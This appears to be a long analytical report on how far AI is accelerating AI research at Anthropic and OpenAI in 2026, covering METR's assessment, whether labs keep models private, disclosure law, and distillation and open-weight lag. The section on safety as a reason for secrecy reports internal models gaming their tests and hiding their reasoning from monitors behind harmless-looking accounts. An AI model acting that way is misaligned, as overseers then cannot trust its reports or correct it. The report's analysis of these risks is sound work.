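Anthropic's internal experiments avoid some of these problems by giving people and AI the same goal and scoring the results. In the training-code exercise, Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52 times in April 2026, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. This shows superhuman performance at one part of the job, where every attempt quickly produces a clear score.

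The safety-research project from the same month, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, was more open-ended. Expected scores ranged from the weak model's own score to the score the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23% of the gap between these scores, while the Claude agents closed 97%. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for example, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

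The agents spent a combined 800 hours on the problem, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. That is still cheap for a company with plenty of chips. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An improvement that works only in the experiment cannot help build a better successor, so the 97% overstates what the agents contributed to AI development.

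Anthropic's test of research judgment suggests a similar limit. Claude's success rate was 64% when researchers had gone wrong and about 20% when they had chosen well, which would average about 42% if the two cases were equally common. A researcher could still benefit from asking Claude, but would do worse by always following its advice.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these measures shows whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses that question directly and is the most informative evidence so far. A small team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining internal data on benchmark scores, training, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not test the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team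 found most informative.

The published analysis uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR placed each model on a timeline and compared the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 with the trend since then. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that one date used was the day a model became available to most employees, which let METR include models the company never released.

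Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. The exact multiple depends heavily on the method.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
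|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Main analysis, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| Most team members' overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

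The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not include uncertainty from the choice of models or assumptions, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers, also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), suggests that the acceleration is at least partly specific to Anthropic.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the increase. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. That share is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on it. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice.

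One researcher told METR that AI might be speeding up research by letting people try far more ideas. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found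 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Rival explanations

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI. This training uses large amounts of reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of LessWrong comments by a pseudonymous writer, points out that the industry's best models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not double in the same way until late 2025.

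This explains the timing well, and it fits both the lower figure for all developers and METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It is less clear whether a single change in training could sustain the faster pace for a whole year. But OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024, so the benchmark data alone cannot rule that out. METR's case for AI as the main cause by October 2026 depends on evidence outsiders cannot see.

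Anthropic's progress may instead have jumped once, when it built the larger Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models could support this reading but argues that the unreleased ones do not. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also matched the data well, so progress may have both jumped and sped up. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later progress look faster.

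The acceleration could still imply a very large uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the result. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power is growing no faster than before, software has to provide all the extra progress. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of the total, it would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

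Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labor and chips matter equally, the uplift must be the square of the gain in software progress. Cotra allows for a gain of 2 to 3 times, which requires an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes even more labor, and Cotra arrives at an uplift of about 10. That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the agreement is weak support. For example, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4 if Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 replaces one half. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it cannot show whether the cause was AI or reasoning training.

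### Beyond well-specified tasks

METR's result applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a model can grade, but research also includes work that is harder to define. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it doesn't measure how much Claude sped up the research as a whole.

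OpenAI published more detailed figures on its own research in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, which shows how much OpenAI relies on the agents but not what it gets in return. In September, OpenAI had said that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much.

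Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such records from real work show much weaker abilities than benchmarks do. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on real tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, while extrapolating from benchmarks gives more than 26 hours. Some of the gap may exist because real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI, but it has not published comparable data.

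METR's figure of 1.9 could overstate or understate progress in practical research ability if benchmarks capture that ability poorly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

### Recursion or assistance

AI clearly assists research at the leading companies. This is enough to count as the weak loop Genewein and colleagues describe, but stricter definitions also require that AI's help makes the next model better at assisting research.

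By METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing at 2.0 times its old pace and AI contributes 0.8 of the 2.0, which would make AI responsible for roughly 40% of current progress. Later Claude models are also better at research tasks than earlier ones, and part of that gain must come from the earlier models' work unless AI's contributions improve everything except research ability. The company-level feedback loop is therefore probably recursive already, though the 40% figure depends on METR's subjective estimate of AI's share. Nobody has tested the link directly by comparing a model built with AI's contributions to one built without them.

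METR believes AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

It is also too early to say whether the gains compound. A fixed amount of help from AI would speed up progress once, while help that grows with each model would keep speeding it up, unless harder problems took up the extra effort. If Cotra is right, the uplift must already be growing just to maintain the doubled pace. The benchmark record since October 2025 is too short and noisy to show whether the pace is steadily increasing. Reasoning training could explain one increase in Anthropic's pace, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, but a second increase with no similar change in training would be much harder to explain unless AI's help were growing.

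## Would a developer keep it private?

A company whose model can do AI research can sell access to it, reserve it for its own staff, or do some of both. Sales pay for chips and salaries, but the customers may include rivals who use the model to catch up. If the company keeps the model to itself, it can use it solely to build the successor. A single project is much more likely to pull far ahead if companies keep their models private.

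Every model is private at first. Anthropic, for example, gives separate dates for when its staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it released the model. The important questions are how long a developer keeps a model private and how far that model is ahead of anything on sale.

### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked about this in interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large AI conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts, some from a training program for AI safety researchers, and through earlier interviewees' suggestions of people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before.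 Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the participants stayed anonymous. The interviewer asked them to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research, then asked whether organizations would release such models or keep them internal.

Seventeen of the 25 people in the study expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But in a separate count of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, only ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. Four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

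Part of the difference comes from the different totals, since 17 of 25 is 68% and 10 of 20 is 50%. The two statements also differ in meaning. Someone who expects companies to hold back more and more of their best work, but still expects some of them to sell a model that can do AI research, would be among the 17 but not the ten.

Field and colleagues do not reconcile the counts. The mixed answers cannot explain the whole gap, because ten and six make only 16. At least one of the 17 must have given an answer that the researchers classed in the second count as unclear or as a prediction of public release. Most of the interviewees expected more secrecy, but fewer than half of the 25 clearly predicted that companies would keep such models to themselves.

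The sample was not random, and people who agree to talk about intelligence explosions have probably thought about them more than most. Claude used the transcripts to sort the answers into "internal", "mixed" and "public", and a single researcher identified the reasons people gave. The totals are therefore rough, and a difference of one or two interviews means little.

### Reasons for and against

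The table shows how many interviews contained each reason. One interview can count in several rows.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Secrecy | 12 |
| Scarce computing power | Secrecy | 10 |
| Fear that others will copy or misuse the model | Secrecy | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investors, and pressure from rivals' releases | Release | 10 |
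| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| The company's business model and culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers' knowledge of their own fields | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

The most common reason for secrecy is that a company that rents out its best research model helps its competitors build better models. A second reason is that chips answering customers' questions cannot do research at the same time. A former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries.

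Suppose customers would pay $200,000 for the work the same chips could do. Selling that work would bring in $100,000 after costs, while research would bring in $900,000 worth of labor after costs. The company should prefer research until another $100,000 of computing power produces less than $200,000 worth of research labor. That could happen well before all its chips are in use for research, because extra automated researchers add less and less if they all have to wait for experiments.

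Saving on salaries also does not bring in money to pay for computing power. Suppose the company spends $10 billion a year on computing power and investors provide $4 billion, so customers have to supply the other $6 billion. If customers pay $2 for every $1 of computing power they use, the company must devote $3 billion of it to them and can keep $7 billion for research. Even with a tenfold advantage for internal use, the company therefore has to keep selling unless investors will cover the full $10 billion.

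The founder of a start-up thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy because many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their employers "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. Holding back a model is also expensive when rivals are selling theirs. The financial pressure to release models has probably increased at Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026.

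Government intervention is a weaker reason to expect public release than the number of people who raised it suggests. One company researcher expected the US government to step in and said "the FBI would raid them". Others imagined a gradual process, with transparency rules, required tests and access for government agencies. Intervention might end the company's monopoly without giving the public access, because a government agency could be the only outsider able to use the secret model.

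A company that depends on selling access to its models is less free to withhold one than a laboratory inside a large technology company with other income. Some interviewees thought culture mattered too, and contrasted Meta's tradition of openness with OpenAI's more closed approach.

The argument from customers' knowledge resembles Hanson's case for trade. AI companies know little about most other industries, so a drug company or a bank may find valuable uses for a model that its developer would never think of. The researcher who expected the FBI raid also saw "vast incentives" for AI companies to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. The argument is persuasive for medicine or finance but weaker for AI research, the one field where the developer already has the expertise.

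### Selling less than the best

A company can keep its best model private and still sell others. One doctoral student expected developers to train a large model and never release it, because it would cost too much to run for customers and because rivals could train their own models on its answers. Developers would instead sell smaller, cheaper models distilled from it.

In the example above, selling a smaller, weaker model also frees chips for research. Suppose the smaller model needs a third of the computing power per answer and customers pay half as much for each answer. Every $1 of computing power then produces three times as many answers at half the price, so it earns $3 instead of $2. The company can raise its $6 billion with $2 billion of computing power, which leaves $8 billion of computing power for research. It could therefore prefer to sell the weaker model even if it didn't fear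 copying.

Keeping the best model private and selling a weaker one works only while the weaker model can compete. If a rival sells its full-strength model, customers may leave, and the first company then has to offer something better. Competition therefore limits how far public models can fall behind private ones, as long as at least one strong developer chooses to sell its best model.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to sell a strong model, Claude Fable 5, while limiting its help with building frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage about this in the system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Anthropic wrote that recent models could accelerate their own development, so it had made Fable less effective on requests such as designing training infrastructure or AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but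 hidden changes to the prompt or to the model's internal processing would make its answers less useful without the user knowing.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Willison objected to a model that silently gave worse answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Anthropic backed away from the policy after many researchers protested.

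The episode shows that a developer can try to limit a model's usefulness for AI research while keeping it useful for other work. But customers who suspect hidden limits may trust the model less for ordinary programming, which uses many of the same skills.

A developer could also sell what the model produces. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that some people would keep the most capable systems inside the top companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. A customer might then receive a finished proof or a drug design without being able to direct the model that made it. Such a service would help rivals' AI research much less than open-ended access would.

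### The gap between private and public models in 2026

Events in 2026 support the interviewees who expected secrecy, but not completely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

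Anonymous sources are hard to check, but public evidence shows that the private models are strong. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results are in mathematics, so they do not measure how far ahead the models are in AI research.

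The companies also kept releasing strong models, sometimes in quick succession, so they don't seem to have stopped selling their progress. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and that Mythos followed two months later.

OpenAI may have kept at least one model private for only a short time. Its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from roughly $150 in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guessed that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He wrote this on 6 September, after the release, so if he is right, staff had the model for only about six weeks before the public did. In six weeks, a company that improves its models twice as fast as it used to would make the progress that previously took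 about three months.

Even after a release, the developer can do more with the model than its customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. That figure is very loose, but companies clearly use more. A company can have thousands of copies work on one research problem, while most customers pay for a few.

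### Safety as a separate reason

The interviews and the reports of 2026 differ most in the reasons they give for secrecy. The interviewees who mentioned security worried mainly that other people would copy a model or use it irresponsibly. Mills's sources worried about the models themselves, which had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Training by reward had taught them to exploit flaws in the tests they had to pass. Some hid their reasoning from the people and programs monitoring them, or wrote a harmless-looking account of it.

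Keeping a model private removes much of the danger that comes from customers, but staff still face any danger that comes from the model itself, and they may give it access to the company's code and let it work on its successor. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

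Outsiders can't tell just from a model not being on sale whether the company is withholding it for safety or for advantage. The company's internal use of the model would help distinguish the two. A company concerned only about safety would also restrict the model's use in AI research, where a hidden fault could pass into the next generation, whereas one that wanted an advantage would use it there as much as possible. A company could also use the model in research with some restrictions, for example by letting it write training code but not run it unsupervised.

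Some commercial incentives also favor release. Many of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety and release the models too soon. The interviewees thought the need for revenue would encourage openness, but it could also lead a company to sell a dangerous model. Public release gives outsiders more information, but it is not necessarily safer.

### What METR could not publish

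A company can also sell its models while keeping secret how it makes them and how fast it is progressing. In the clearest case, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data and staff for an assessment, in return for the right to remove any non-public information from the published report.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Interviewees most often gave the same reason for keeping a model secret, but here Anthropic applied it to knowledge. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted parts, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

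These rights make it harder for a company to mislead readers with redactions, but outsiders still cannot check the reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that the redacted parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether Anthropic's acceleration can continue. Other researchers have to rely on METR's judgment on that question, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

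METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its assessments, although companies give it access to their models. It therefore has less reason than a paid consultant to please Anthropic. But it got the data because Anthropic invited it, and no other leading company has let an outside group publish a comparable study of its acceleration.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", so readers of the public version could not tell how close to twofold the company thought the speedup was.

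METR agreed with the February report that there was very little risk of the models of the time causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to rely on. The report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further material that the public did not receive, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

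Anthropic has nevertheless published more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with volunteering a lot of new information in August, some of it alarming, but he assumes that it did not silently leave out the worst. Readers cannot check that assumption, and Anthropic could stop making these voluntary disclosures.

### What the law requires

As Chan and Huamani observe, the public learns about AI's risks mainly from the companies that build it, and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to regulate themselves. California and the European Union have passed binding rules, but both sets of rules cover companies' internal use of models much less than models on sale.

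California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

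The state's public-records law does not cover these summaries. A developer must publish a model report only when it makes a new model available to others. It could therefore use an unreleased model for a year while the public saw only the developer's general procedures, although it would have to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models mainly when a company places them on the EU market. Its introductory text exempts a model that the company uses only for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exemption covers a model that builds its own successor, because the company may later sell the successor and the Act does not directly address that case.

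Neither law makes companies publish how much of their research is done by AI or how much faster their models are improving. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favored some form of transparency, and their most common proposals included mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research and more visibility into internal deployment. The US Congress could also demand documents from a single company. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic, which could get lawmakers the full METR report.

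### Barring the leader from its own model

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, proposed a more radical rule in a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, "by definition", stop advancing and that no lab would gain a dangerous amount of power. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite, because it used its best model for its own research while planning to limit the model's help to others.

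Even if every company obeyed the rule, the best models would keep improving, though probably more slowly than if each leader could use its best model for research immediately. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some test and company B's scores 95. A has to do its research with an older model that scores 90, but B can use A's best model to build one that scores 101. B now leads and has to stop using its own best model for research. A can use B's model instead, and might build one that scores 103.

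The example supports Howard's other claim much better. The companies stay close together because each new leader has to share its advantage with its competitors and cannot use it to extend its lead. The rule would therefore make a single winner less likely, but it would also help every serious competitor move closer to the frontier.

A leader has little commercial reason to accept such terms. The rule would also force it to release its best model, a step many of Mills's sources considered unsafe. And somebody would have to check that the leader's researchers were not using the model. One interviewee, a researcher at a leading company, thought verifying compliance with limits on AI research would be "a nightmare".

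Howard himself would rather open recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. He aimed his proposal at companies that say they want a slowdown while they hold the best model. Anthropic came closer to fitting that description on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Unreleased models are another problem for the rule. If the ranking included only public models, a company could avoid the restriction by keeping its best one private and using it for research. Ranking private models too would require companies to reveal them to someone who could test them, and neither California's law nor the EU's provides for that.

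## How improvements spread beyond their developer

Outsiders can obtain the advances behind a private model without its owner's consent. They might observe an improvement, hire someone who understands it, steal it or discover it themselves. They also need the means to use it, which may be harder to get than the improvement itself.

| Kind of improvement | How it leaves the company | What a rival still needs |
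|---|---|---|
| An idea that fits in a sentence | Announcements, gossip, independent rediscovery | Experiments to make it work |
| A published method | Papers and shared code | Engineers and computing power |
| Weights | Release, leak or theft | Chips to run the model |
| Skills visible in a model's answers | Distillation | Access to the model and a good model of its own |
| Know-how tied to private data, infrastructure and computing power | Staff changing jobs | The data, infrastructure and computing power |

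### Ideas and published methods

Reasoning training rewards a model for working through problems before it answers, an idea simple enough to state in one sentence. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other companies followed within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, perhaps a tenth as many as o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

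Once o1 existed, rivals knew even without a leak that reasoning training worked, and they could justify spending heavily on it. Epoch AI also repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. One explanation for Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 is that it benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If both accounts are right, Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks but took about a year to get most of the benefit.

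A competent team can build a similar system from even a rough description. When Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew its general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months, a small group of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The group's paper and the full AlphaFold 2 paper came out on the same day in July 2021.

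When a developer publishes a method, its rivals don't have to guess how it works. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and other developers had built several open versions by the end of the year. But publication also helps the strongest companies, because they read their smaller rivals' papers. DeepSeek has published methods that save memory and computation, and a richer company can apply them to far more chips.

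### Weights and answers

Weights are files, so anyone who obtains them can copy them. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. Many developers now publish weights deliberately, and they cannot take a release back once other people have copies.

A rival that obtains a model's weights does not necessarily learn how to make the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. But for recursive self-improvement, copying the model could be more useful than copying the method. If the model can do AI research, a rival with its weights and enough chips could run the same automated researchers as the leader and have them work on the missing recipe.

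A rival without the weights can still use distillation, which means sending the stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. About 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with only 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%.

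Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work. A model usually also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well about many kinds of tasks. A rival cannot send questions to a model that its developer keeps private, so distillation mainly helps followers catch up with models already on sale.

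### The dispute over Chinese distillation

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, the total was 100 billion tokens, 25 times the number used to distill R1.

The US government made the same complaint in September. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies said that Chinese companies had drawn on American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026).

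The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The committee recommended making illicit extraction more costly and building an American alternative to China's open-weight models.

In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. These uses help China offset US limits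 on its access to advanced chips.

One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's analysis fits the second view better. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and distillation alone probably can't make up for such a large difference. MiniMax and Zhipu also spent much more on computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they were only copying.

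### New companies and open projects

Much of what a leading company knows never appears in its papers or its models' answers. Its staff know which experiments failed, which data helped, and how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. They take some of this knowledge with them when they leave.

Researchers took their expertise to Recursive Superintelligence, a company devoted to self-improving AI. Richard Socher, formerly head of AI research at the software maker Salesforce, founded it with seven other researchers, including Josh Tobin, Jeff Clune and Tim Shi from OpenAI and Yuandong Tian from Meta. By May 2026 it had raised more than $650 million at a valuation of more than $4 billion and had fewer than 30 employees, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). A separate company, Ricursive Intelligence, has a similar goal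 and is also worth about $4 billion.

These companies show that people and money can move quickly, but neither company has shown that it can match the leaders. Socher said his company would need years to build its planned technology. Its $650 million is also far less than the tens of billions of dollars that a single data center for a leading company will soon cost. A start-up of this size probably needs a method that works with far less computing power than the leaders use.

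Almost anyone can download Karpathy's autoresearch or an open version of AlphaEvolve, connect it to an open-weight model and run a simple improvement loop without a leading company's permission. The gains can spread just as easily, since a scaffold that improves one model can also improve another, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did. But Anthropic or OpenAI can also use a better open scaffold, and run it with a stronger model on more chips. Open projects therefore help everyone but don't necessarily bring followers closer to the leaders.

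Computing power cannot be copied. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Private data could become a similar barrier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models continually on feedback from their users. A rival could copy that method but would not have those users' feedback.

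### How far behind open models are

The delay between the best closed model and an open-weight model of the same ability roughly measures how fast improvements spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this delay by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's combined benchmark score. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

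The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so its length depends partly on when it is measured. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Epoch AI estimated it at 6-7 months in October 2026, using a version of its capabilities index that covers only cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

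In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, in its own tests, the best open-weight model was about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. If the difference is real, it matters for recursive self-improvement because AI research also requires long chains of actions.

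The table adds other estimates from Mozilla and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject.

| Date | Measured by | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General benchmarks | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
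| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

These figures do not form a trend, because the tests differ. AISI's own measurements are more comparable over time. They show the lag falling from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026.

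A single release can also change the lag a great deal. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post using other benchmarks, finds the smallest lag only a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. The different benchmarks explain some of this, but R1, unlike V3, was also a reasoning model. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead and other developers catch up by working out how it did so.

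### Why the real gap may be larger

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose OpenAI's staff had GPT-6 Astra six weeks before its release, as Willison guessed. An open-weight model that matched it three months after the release would then have reached that level four and a half months after OpenAI did. Open-weight developers also use their own models before publishing them, which offsets part of the extra six weeks.

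Public benchmarks can also understate how far behind followers are, because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. The LessWrong post finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, but only 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to how well a model handles an unfamiliar research problem.

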